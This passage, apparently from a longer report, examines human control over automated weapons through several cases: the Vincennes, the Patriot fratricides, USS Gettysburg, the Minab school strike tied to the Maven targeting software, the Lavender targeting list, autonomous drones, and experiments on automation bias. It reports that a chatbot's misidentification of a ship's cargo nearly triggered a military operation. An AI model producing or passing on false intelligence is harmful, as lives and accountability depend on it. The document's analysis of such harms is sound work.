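Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked excellently and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on it alone. His superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the captain was entitled to treat the aircraft as hostile until someone proved otherwise. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display might not have saved Flight 655, since the proof had to come from its pilot, who probably didn't know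 that anyone suspected him.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries had to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged that they did this very well, engaging all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. They also shot down two friendly jets, bringing the total in the board's figures to eleven targets.

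The first was a British Tornado returning from a mission on the night of 22 to 23 March. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the crew checked for a friendly identification signal and got no answer. The track met all the classification criteria, so the crew fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed. Both airmen died instantly. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, though it seemed to the airmen to be working.

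FlightGlobal also describes the battery as operating in "autonomous mode", meaning without its usual links to other units. The crew still decided whether to fire, so the battery was under approval control, and they had about a minute to decide. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, many more types than Iraq was likely to have. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their training had taught them to react fast and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms.

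The American and British findings came out on the same day in May 2004 but emphasised different causes. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed equipment on the British aircraft and found that the American crew had followed procedure. The British board accepted that the equipment had probably failed, but named the American classification criteria, rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training as key factors.

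After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had launchers kept on standby, which in effect added a human decision before firing. On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an Iraqi one and fired at its radar, but nobody died. On 2 April, Patriot radars produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, apparently expecting to make a separate decision about firing. The battery was in automatic mode and fired at once, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

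That battery was therefore under supervisory control while the people in charge behaved as if it were under approval control, and they had only seconds to notice. Each of the two batteries made one wrong engagement, which ended when the missiles reached the aircraft. After that, people could only try to prevent another. The standby order was meant to do this, but it did not remove the sources of the false tracks, and its protection ended as soon as somebody lifted it.

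The Defense Science Board blamed several weaknesses that had little to do with the crews' alertness. Patriot's system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, not airspace crowded with friendly jets. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot fire units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could lead to a shoot-down.

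### Misread data and wrong data

The crew of the Vincennes misread or ignored computer data that were largely correct, while the soldiers in Iraq believed computers that were wrong. An order to trust the computers would have saved Flight 655, but the Tornado's crew died because soldiers had learned to trust them. Telling crews to be more sceptical could help in a case like the Tornado's but not in one like Flight 655's. No general instruction about trust could have prevented both accidents, because a crew does not know beforehand which kind of error it is facing.

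A second source of information would have helped in both cases, but it was much easier to obtain on the Vincennes, where the adviser only had to look down. The Patriot crew would have needed a working link to another radar or a headquarters, so their problem was equipment rather than attention. The Defense Science Board's main remedy, more operator involvement and control, fits the F/A-18 case, in which the battery fired before anyone had made a separate decision to shoot. It fits the Tornado case less well, because the Patriot crew already had the authority to refuse but had no information that would have given them a reason to do so.

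In both cases, the display showed an early label without showing how weak the evidence for it was. The "F-14" label on the large screen was based on a single code received only once. The Patriot's symbol for an anti-radiation missile looked the same whether a track fitted the criteria well or only barely. Both crews then took the lack of a reply as further evidence of hostility, although a busy pilot or a failed transponder could also explain it.

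These lessons also apply to systems that learn from data, because they concern how a crew responds to a computer's label, however the computer produced it. Researchers have since studied trust in such labels in controlled experiments. But the cause of an error may be harder to find in a system that learns from data. The British board could read the Patriot's classification criteria and see that they were too broad for Iraq. A neural network has no such list of criteria, so investigators could reproduce the mistake by replaying the same radar data but might still not know which feature of the aircraft had caused it, or whether retraining had removed the problem.

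### The South African gun and the Indian missile

In the next two cases, nobody had decided to attack. On 12 October 2007, at the Lohatlha training ground in South Africa, a computer-aided 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round during a live-fire exercise and shot along the line of guns beside it, killing nine soldiers and injuring 14. Early press reports blamed a software fault and said the gun emptied its magazines of about 500 rounds, while later accounts describe a single short burst. The defence ministry's board of inquiry blamed an undetected mechanical failure, a small sheared pin.

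The dispute matters because writers often cite Lohatlha as an example of a robot weapon going out of control. If the board was right, the gun was reportedly being worked by hand when a part broke, and the accident is weak evidence about software. Outsiders have seen too little of the board's evidence to be sure. On either account, supervision could not have saved those soldiers. A twin-barrelled gun of this type fires about 1,100 rounds a minute, so even in the longer account the firing would have lasted less than half a minute. It stopped when the burst ended or the ammunition ran out. A physical limit on how far each gun could turn would have protected the neighbouring crews whether a pin or the software failed.

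On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and came down near the town of Mian Channu, about 124 kilometres inside the country, without killing anyone. India at first attributed the launch to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022 its air force announced that a court of inquiry had blamed three officers for departing from standard procedures, and that the government had dismissed them. The air force later said in court that the missile's combat connectors were still attached to the launcher's junction box when they should have been disconnected.

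This was an unintended launch in the strict sense, since nobody had given a valid order. No attack was planned, so no form of control over one was in force. Once in the air, the missile was in effect under preset control until it hit the ground. Blaming procedure does not explain why the launcher could fire at all in that condition, which the Vincennes investigators would probably have asked. One of the dismissed officers contested the finding, arguing that the officers had been trained in maintenance, not operations. The absence of a warhead and Pakistan's restraint limited the harm. India did not publicly acknowledge the launch for two days, during which Pakistan's leaders had to judge for themselves whether a nuclear-armed neighbour had fired on purpose.

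### USS Gettysburg

The most recent full inquiry concerns the USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles that night, and the crew had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The Navy published its investigation nearly a year later.

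Nearly every system that should have corrected this mistake was down or impaired. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's equipment for recognising friendly aircraft had been failing on and off for weeks, and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that a helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired, and that the radar plane overhead also had radar trouble. The sailors on watch did not know that the identification equipment was not working. They therefore had both faulty data, as in Iraq, and a false belief about the state of their own systems, as on the Vincennes.

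The two airmen in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. About a minute later the ship fired at a second jet, whose pilot accelerated away. The second missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship's crew targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

By then, the strike group's lawyer had seen that a supposed enemy missile carried a friendly marking, and a voice on the radio had said "Stop shooting at us." Even so, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times. The War Zone reports that cease-fire calls went unheard or ignored. Approval control, with a captain who had full authority to stop, still produced two wrong engagements. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so an order that took almost five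 minutes could not have prevented the second launch. The published accounts do not explain why the crew spared the third jet, although this may be the only point in any of these cases where someone on the firing side held back in time.

A naval officer told reporters that one cause of the accident, a software problem with friendly identification, was "not just a cruiser issue" but affected ships across the board. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. The Navy says it has spent over $55 million since the accident on correcting faults in Aegis.

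Two later cases have not yet produced a comparable report. On 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six airmen survived. Central Command initially referred to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites people familiar with the matter who suspect that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. In December 2026, CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reported a preliminary finding that another American aircraft had shot down an F-16 on 4 December. If these early findings hold, pilots fired in both cases, and neither case will provide much evidence about automated batteries on ships or on the ground.

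### Blame, and the accidents that never happened

The inquiries judged the two Aegis captains by different standards. In 1988 Crowe judged Rogers by what he believed, writing that "given what was in his mind at the time" no other course had been prudent. The Gettysburg investigation judged its captain's decision against "the totality of information available" and called it neither responsible nor prudent. He lost his command over the accident, which killed nobody. By that standard, Rogers's decision would also have been hard to defend, because the correct altitude was available a few feet away from him.

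Operators are often blamed even when the evidence points to other causes. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the Gettysburg accident to missed training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. Training was certainly a problem, since the ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier. But the summary does not mention the failing identification equipment, Link 16 or the software repairs the Navy then had to make throughout the fleet.

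After the Vincennes, the main blame fell on the adviser who had passed on the false report of a descent. Crist issued a letter of censure, but Crowe recommended withdrawing it and the defence secretary agreed. The Pentagon thus cleared the captain and the whole crew, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. Fogarty's report also cleared the machine, saying that Aegis "functioned as designed". *Machine Failing* objects that such verdicts define software failure too narrowly, as a failure to meet written requirements, and so overlook designs that lead operators to make mistakes. It quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it. Fogarty did, however, recommend showing altitude on the large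 screens and making the listening zone follow the selected aircraft.

Investigators may also be too close to the people they judge. Fogarty was Central Command's director of policy and plans, and the task force commander who had agreed to the shot served in the same command. The Vincennes had warned Flight 655 that it was approaching a warship in international waters. In 1992 Crowe acknowledged that the ship had been in Iranian waters, which the public had not learned from the report. Technical records also have gaps. The tapes preserved what most console operators did, but not what the captain and his senior advisers had called up on their own displays.

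The larger gap is that nobody opens an inquiry when a crew checks a target again and holds fire. In the month before the Vincennes accident, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft, only two of them commercial. The investigators counted these encounters, but an account of how crews decided not to shoot would have been more useful and a fairer test of command authority. In the accidents described here, nobody clearly stopped a wrong engagement after it had begun. Losses stayed low because most decisions to fire released only one or two missiles at one target, and because commanders could change orders and equipment afterwards.

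## Reports on AI targeting and autonomous drones in current wars

Investigators of the Vincennes and Gettysburg accidents could question the crews and study the ships' systems. For the wars of the 2020s, the public has mostly had to rely on journalism, much of it based on anonymous officials. Such sources can be right, especially when several agree, but outsiders cannot check what they saw or why they are talking. This matters for the best-documented case, an American strike on an Iranian school, because the official findings cover who died but include almost nothing about why.

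### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The staff had just learned that the war had begun and were phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, so some parents were also in the building. According to Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, a teacher who survived recalled that the second missile came less than a minute after the first.

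A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that an American strike had killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Airwars gives the same figures as a minimum. It identified all 157 by name and found that the children were 13 or younger.

Other totals still circulate. Iranian state media first reported 168 dead, but an Iranian parliamentary spokesman explained that about 40 per cent of the bodies could not be identified early on. In April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars accepts a name from a government list only if an independent source confirms it, so its minimum stood at 152 until it could match more names. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites state media for 168 children and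 14 teachers, but the 168 appears to be the early total for all the dead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead in March.

### How the school became a target

The school building had once been part of a compound belonging to the naval arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. Satellite images from 2013 show it inside the compound's walls. By October 2016 a new wall separated it from the rest of the compound, and by August 2017 the images show a football pitch. The school also had a website.

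American military records still labelled the site a Guard facility in 2026, Bloomberg reported in September, citing people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises their account. The New York Times (2026) had already reported in March that preliminary findings pointed to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Times report also suggests that nobody had updated the entry because Iran's navy was not a priority for the agency, which was more concerned with Iran's missiles and with China and North Korea.

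Pentagon staff apparently knew the record was old. The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". Sgourdou (2026), writing for HuffPost Greece, adds from the same CNN report that senior commanders approved several strikes despite such warnings, while short of staff and under pressure to finish the target list. The school was therefore probably not the only site listed on the basis of an old entry.

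The Maven Smart System, the US military's decision-support software, then recommended the site as a target for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said Maven had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours in earlier conflicts to minutes, and that some staff at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, trusted its recommendations too much. Officials also told Bloomberg that President Trump had waited until only days before the attack to ask for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to compile the list.

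Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. A proper check need not have taken long. The American military said it struck 6,000 targets in the first two weeks of the war. Checking each one for ten minutes would take 1,000 hours, which 13 people could work in two ordinary weeks. Ten minutes should be enough to find a football pitch in a recent image, or a school's website, though not to reveal a hidden bunker.

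David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to launch the strike. He spoke on the record, but he was not involved in the strike. Pentagon officials also say that commanders make all such decisions. If so, the strike needed a person's approval before launch, and everything known about how that control failed comes from anonymous sources.

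Operators can redirect a Tomahawk, the type of cruise missile that hit the school, in flight. In principle, someone could have stopped the attack until shortly before impact, but nobody who believed the label had a reason to. After the first impact, less than a minute remained to save those who had survived it.

There was more time before the later strikes on the area. Iranian media began reporting at 1:47 p.m. that missiles had hit a girls' school, and more strikes followed at about 2:30. The research group Forensic Architecture argues that American forces could have used this interval to reassess the target. An anonymous official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military almost immediately had evidence that the school site had been struck. It is not publicly known how quickly that evidence reached anyone with the authority to halt more attacks.

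### Accident, recklessness and the unpublished inquiry

According to Anzalone (2026, *UN Report*), the UN mission found that the United States had "intentionally targeted a school building". By "intentionally", the mission meant that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. It rejected the possibility that they had gone astray during an attack on the base next door. This fits the leaked accounts, in which staff aimed at the building because they thought it was military.

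If the commander believed this, the strike was an unintended engagement. But the mission also found that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. A commander who attacks despite seeing a warning that a record is out of date accepts some chance of hitting a school without intending to. Whether Minab was an accident therefore depends partly on who saw the alerts and what information they contained. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated data "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

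The mission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than the standard of proof in a criminal trial. Lotz (2026), in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*, therefore says that the United States "may have" committed war crimes. Press accounts quote passages about different offences from the mission's report. Anzalone quotes one on launching an indiscriminate attack, and EconoTimes quotes one on making a civilian object the target.

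The Pentagon has not published the findings of its own inquiry into the strike. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members who were involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress called for the findings to be released (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 October Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date, and two days later Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections of 3 November. A week after the elections, the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

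The United States has not formally accepted responsibility either. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified only that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. In March, Trump had blamed Iran, though Iran is not known to have any Tomahawks.

### How much the software contributed

The false label was in the records before Maven read them, and no one claims in the published accounts that the software made up the target. Planners have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had mistaken the building for a military supply office, and the databases they checked still showed the embassy at its old address.

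Maven could still have made the error more likely to lead to a strike. Presenting an old database entry as a recommendation makes it look already checked rather than in need of checking. The faster process also removed hours in which a planner might have opened a recent image. Bloomberg's sources describe both overconfidence and speed, and the overconfidence resembles automation bias.

CNN's sources instead blame people who chose to go ahead despite a warning from the information systems that the data were old. This would be closer to the opposite of automation bias, because staff disregarded a machine's warning. Both accounts could be true, since a planner in a hurry may both accept a recommendation and skip an alert. But they suggest different remedies, because training people to distrust Maven would do little about commanders who knowingly skipped a check.

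Speed also matters because preparing more targets from the same flawed records leads to more wrong strikes. Suppose one entry in a thousand is badly out of date and nobody catches it. A staff that can prepare 600 targets in two weeks would expect 0.6 wrong strikes, and a staff that uses software to prepare 6,000 in the same time would expect six. The harm would be ten times as great even though the software was no less accurate than the people it replaced.

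The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. It said that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. Central Command declined to comment on AI's role while the inquiry was under way, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

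Maven's logs could probably settle much of the dispute. They might show whether the recommendation displayed the record's age, how long reviewers had the recommendation open, and how many other old entries they rejected. Even without them, it is reasonable to conclude that software carried the error forward and that people had the authority to stop it, but how much of the blame belongs to the software is still unknown.

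### What Central Command changed

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which supplies the software, made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military also draws on more open-source information and has tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

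Using open-source information is the most promising of these changes, because it can contradict the military's own records. In Minab, that information would have included the school's website. It will help less in places with little information online, and an enemy could fake a civilian presence to protect a real base.

The published descriptions do not make clear whether the new flags only alert planners or lock a target off the list until someone has confirmed its status from recent evidence. Alerts would be weaker protection, because a planner can ignore one and leave the target on the list. According to CNN's sources, the old system already had alerts, and staff ignored them.

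Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so an analyst who rejects a wrong target does not remove the wrong entry, which can mislead the next person or program that reads it. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old intelligence will lead to deadly errors. While the inquiry is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether the changes address what went wrong.

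### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the same war, an intelligence report circulated across the US military falsely claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used an AI chatbot that misidentified the cargo, and American aircraft were already airborne by the time anyone found the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing anonymous sources.

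The chatbot produced an incorrect statement about the cargo, and the analyst put it into a report. There it appeared as military intelligence rather than a chatbot's answer, and readers could give it whatever trust they normally give an analyst's work. The report went to people who could act on it but had not seen the exchange with the chatbot. They began planning, and aircraft took off.

As in Minab, people treated the information as more authoritative as it was passed along, although nobody had added any evidence. The analyst was best placed to stop the claim, because everyone later in the chain had to ask where it came from before they could doubt it.

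A very late check of the intelligence stopped the operation. It found a mistake that removed the reason for the mission, so stopping it did not depend on an operator noticing a fault in a weapon. Any earlier approvals had not caught the mistake, because the people giving them were judging how to respond to a nuclear cargo rather than whether there was one.

The slow pace also helped, because a cargo ship may be at sea for days and a false claim about its cargo can still be caught after several hours of planning. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to decide. If the same false report had concerned a missile about to launch, the correction might have come after the attack.

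Nobody is reported to have died, which makes this a near miss. The stakes were still high because an American operation against a Chinese ship would have involved two nuclear powers. Chinese leaders would have known that the accusation was false and might have taken an honest mistake for a pretext.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The staff in both American cases dealt with individual sites or ships, while in Gaza, according to Israeli officers, software produced a list of tens of thousands of people. On 3 April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. The investigation relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023.

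Lavender was reportedly trained on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It searched for similar features in other people, such as being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone above a threshold could become a target, so officers could lengthen the target list by lowering the threshold. The list held about 37,000 people at its longest.

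The officers said the army approved automatic use of these lists about two weeks into the war. Staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was correct about 90 per cent of the time. After that, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to make sure the target was a man, and one described his role as a "stamp of approval".

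At that pace, one officer would need about 206 hours, or five working weeks, to go through all 37,000 names. If one in ten were wrong, the list would contain about 3,700 people who were not militants. That figure is uncertain because the error rate comes from a sample. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. Not everyone on the list was attacked, so none of these numbers is a count of deaths.

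Checking the target's sex could catch very few of these errors. The armed groups have hardly any women members, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. But the officers said that Lavender also confused militants with police and civil defence workers, with relatives, and with people who had the same name or had taken over a militant's old phone. Most men misidentified in these ways would pass the check. The review was therefore formally an approval control, but it gave almost no protection.

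Attacks could also go wrong when the target was correctly identified. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted officers when a target entered his family home, which the army often bombed at night. Sometimes hours passed between the alert and the attack, and the bomb killed the man's family after he had left.

Much of the harm in this account was not accidental. The officers said the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 to kill a senior commander. The deaths of misidentified men are harder to classify, because no commander wanted to kill any particular one of them. But an army that uses a list knowing that 10 per cent of the names are wrong has accepted such deaths in advance.

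The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as simply a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

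The first part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a public talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. A colonel introduced only as Yoav, from Israel's signals-intelligence unit, Unit 8200, described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups by their resemblance to known ones, and stressed that people made the decisions. The talk supports the claim that such tools existed, but the 20-second reviews and the 10 per cent error rate are supported only by the six officers' accounts.

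The military's rule and the officers' account are compatible, because an army can require an independent examination of every target while its staff, with dozens of names to clear each day, spend 20 seconds on each. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would show how long they spent on it, but Israel has not published any.

### Drones that choose targets after launch

In all these cases a person approved an action after reading the software's output. Russia and Ukraine have a strong reason to do without that approval, because each side jams the radio links that the other's operators use to steer drones. Commonly, the operator picks a vehicle on the video screen and software follows it for the last few hundred metres, so a person still chooses the target. If the drone instead searches an area and picks a vehicle itself, it is an autonomous weapon, and any remaining human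 control consists of limits set in advance.

The two are very difficult to tell apart from the ground, because in either case a drone flies in without a working radio link and hits a truck. Wreckage helps only a little. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets with AI, and pointed to the powerful computer on board. Such a computer could run that software, but it could also just help the drone navigate without satellite signals.

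It is still unclear whether a drone attacked people autonomously in Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that forces there had used weapons, including a Turkish drone called the Kargu-2, that were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone while operating autonomously, though many news outlets interpreted the report that way. The manufacturer said that an operator had to confirm each attack.

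Two reports from the war in Ukraine describe drones said to choose their targets after launch. One covers a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, and the other covers an attack in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 that reportedly killed three civilians. The drones' autonomy has not been established in either case. Confirming it would require the drone's software and mission settings, or a flight log showing that nobody had marked the target before the drone lost its connection.

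Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia also show how much the risk to civilians depends on the limits people set beforehand on where a drone can operate. Russian forces captured Bakhmut in 2023 after months of fighting that destroyed most of it and drove out nearly all its inhabitants. A drone confined to such an area can misidentify a vehicle with little risk to civilians. Zaporizhzhia is the name of both a large city and the region around it. The same drone, with the same error rate, would be far more dangerous in the city's streets.

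Time limits are also more reliable than area limits. A small drone's battery limits its flight time whatever its software does. An area limit depends on the drone knowing where it is. Jamming satellite navigation can prevent that, and jamming is the reason for giving the drone autonomy in the first place. A commander who relies on a boundary drawn on a map is therefore relying on a safeguard that the enemy is already attacking. Neither the Bakhmut nor the Zaporizhzhia report establishes that a programmed boundary was in force and held.

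If a drone selected the target in Zaporizhzhia itself, it could do no more harm after it exploded. To stop the next one, someone would have to learn what had happened, which is slow when the drone sends back no pictures.

### Why these cases give no accident rate

Dividing the one school by the 6,000 targets of the war's first two weeks would give a misleading error rate, because both the number of wrong strikes and the number of targets Maven recommended are unknown. Reporters learned about Minab because more than a hundred children died in a building that anyone could identify as a school. They might never hear of a wrong strike that killed two people at a remote farm, or might take it for a correct one. The UN mission also examined a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd. There is no public count of how many of the 6,000 targets Maven had recommended, so the denominator is missing too.

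Lavender's 10 per cent is the share of names in a sample that were wrong, not the share of attacks that were wrong. Some of the people wrongly named were never attacked, and some attacks killed the wrong people even though the name was right. For the Chinese ship, calculating a rate would require knowing how many intelligence reports analysts write with a chatbot's help, including those whose errors a colleague quietly corrected. For the drones, it would require the number of launches, which armies that use such weapons have little reason to publish.

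Even a reliable rate would show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous only if it were compared with the rate for similar targets that people chose without AI, under similar pressure and with the same old records. The American military could perhaps make this comparison with its own files. It could draw random samples of sites that Maven recommended and sites that staff found unaided, then have analysts check both against recent images, without knowing which sites came from Maven, and count the schools in each sample.

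## Experiments on how well people catch machine errors

Outsiders cannot count the errors in Maven's or Lavender's output, but experimenters can plant a known number of errors and count how many of them people catch. Psychologists divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not report. Approving a wrong target that a machine recommended is a commission error, and failing to notice that a weapon has gone wrong is usually an omission error.

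### Wrong instructions and missing alerts

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both mistakes in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified version of a pilot's work. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but said the map and gauges were always right.

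Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), while those without it missed 0.18 of them (3 per cent). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although checking the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

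The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underrated it, so blind faith in the machine does not explain these results. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still raised the average number of correct responses from 83.68 to 88.67. Students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid would have increased the total harm if a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the other 88. In targeting, the ratio could be far higher, because an ordinary mistake might leave a lorry undamaged while a wrong instruction could lead to an attack on a school.

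### How knowledge of AI changes reliance

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries, on a military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested or still being tested, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

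Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the predicted rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

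These differences are modest, and changing an answer is not itself a mistake, since about half the advice was right. The results for participants who had done badly in practice are better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. When those with little AI background changed an answer on an algorithm's advice, the change was an improvement about half the time, compared with nearly 70 per cent of the time for those with the most background. Skill at the task also mattered, since people who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after more than 25 per cent of AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for people with perfect practice scores.

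### Tests with cadets, soldiers and officers

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. These figures include trials in which the advice was right, so this error was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and AI background.

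The gap is large, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar, and fewer than half of those invited took part. They were also much better at identifying aircraft. When practising, they scored 77 per cent, while the civilians scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

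Kahn and colleagues also measured algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the algorithm is better. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably too high. The analysis is supposed to cover only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but its 516 cadet trials are close to the 520 or so that 236 cadets would produce if every easier round with AI advice counted. This suggests that it also includes advice that agreed with the first answer. Cadets who kept a correct answer that matched the advice would then be counted as having rejected correct advice.

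Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against relying too much on a single study.

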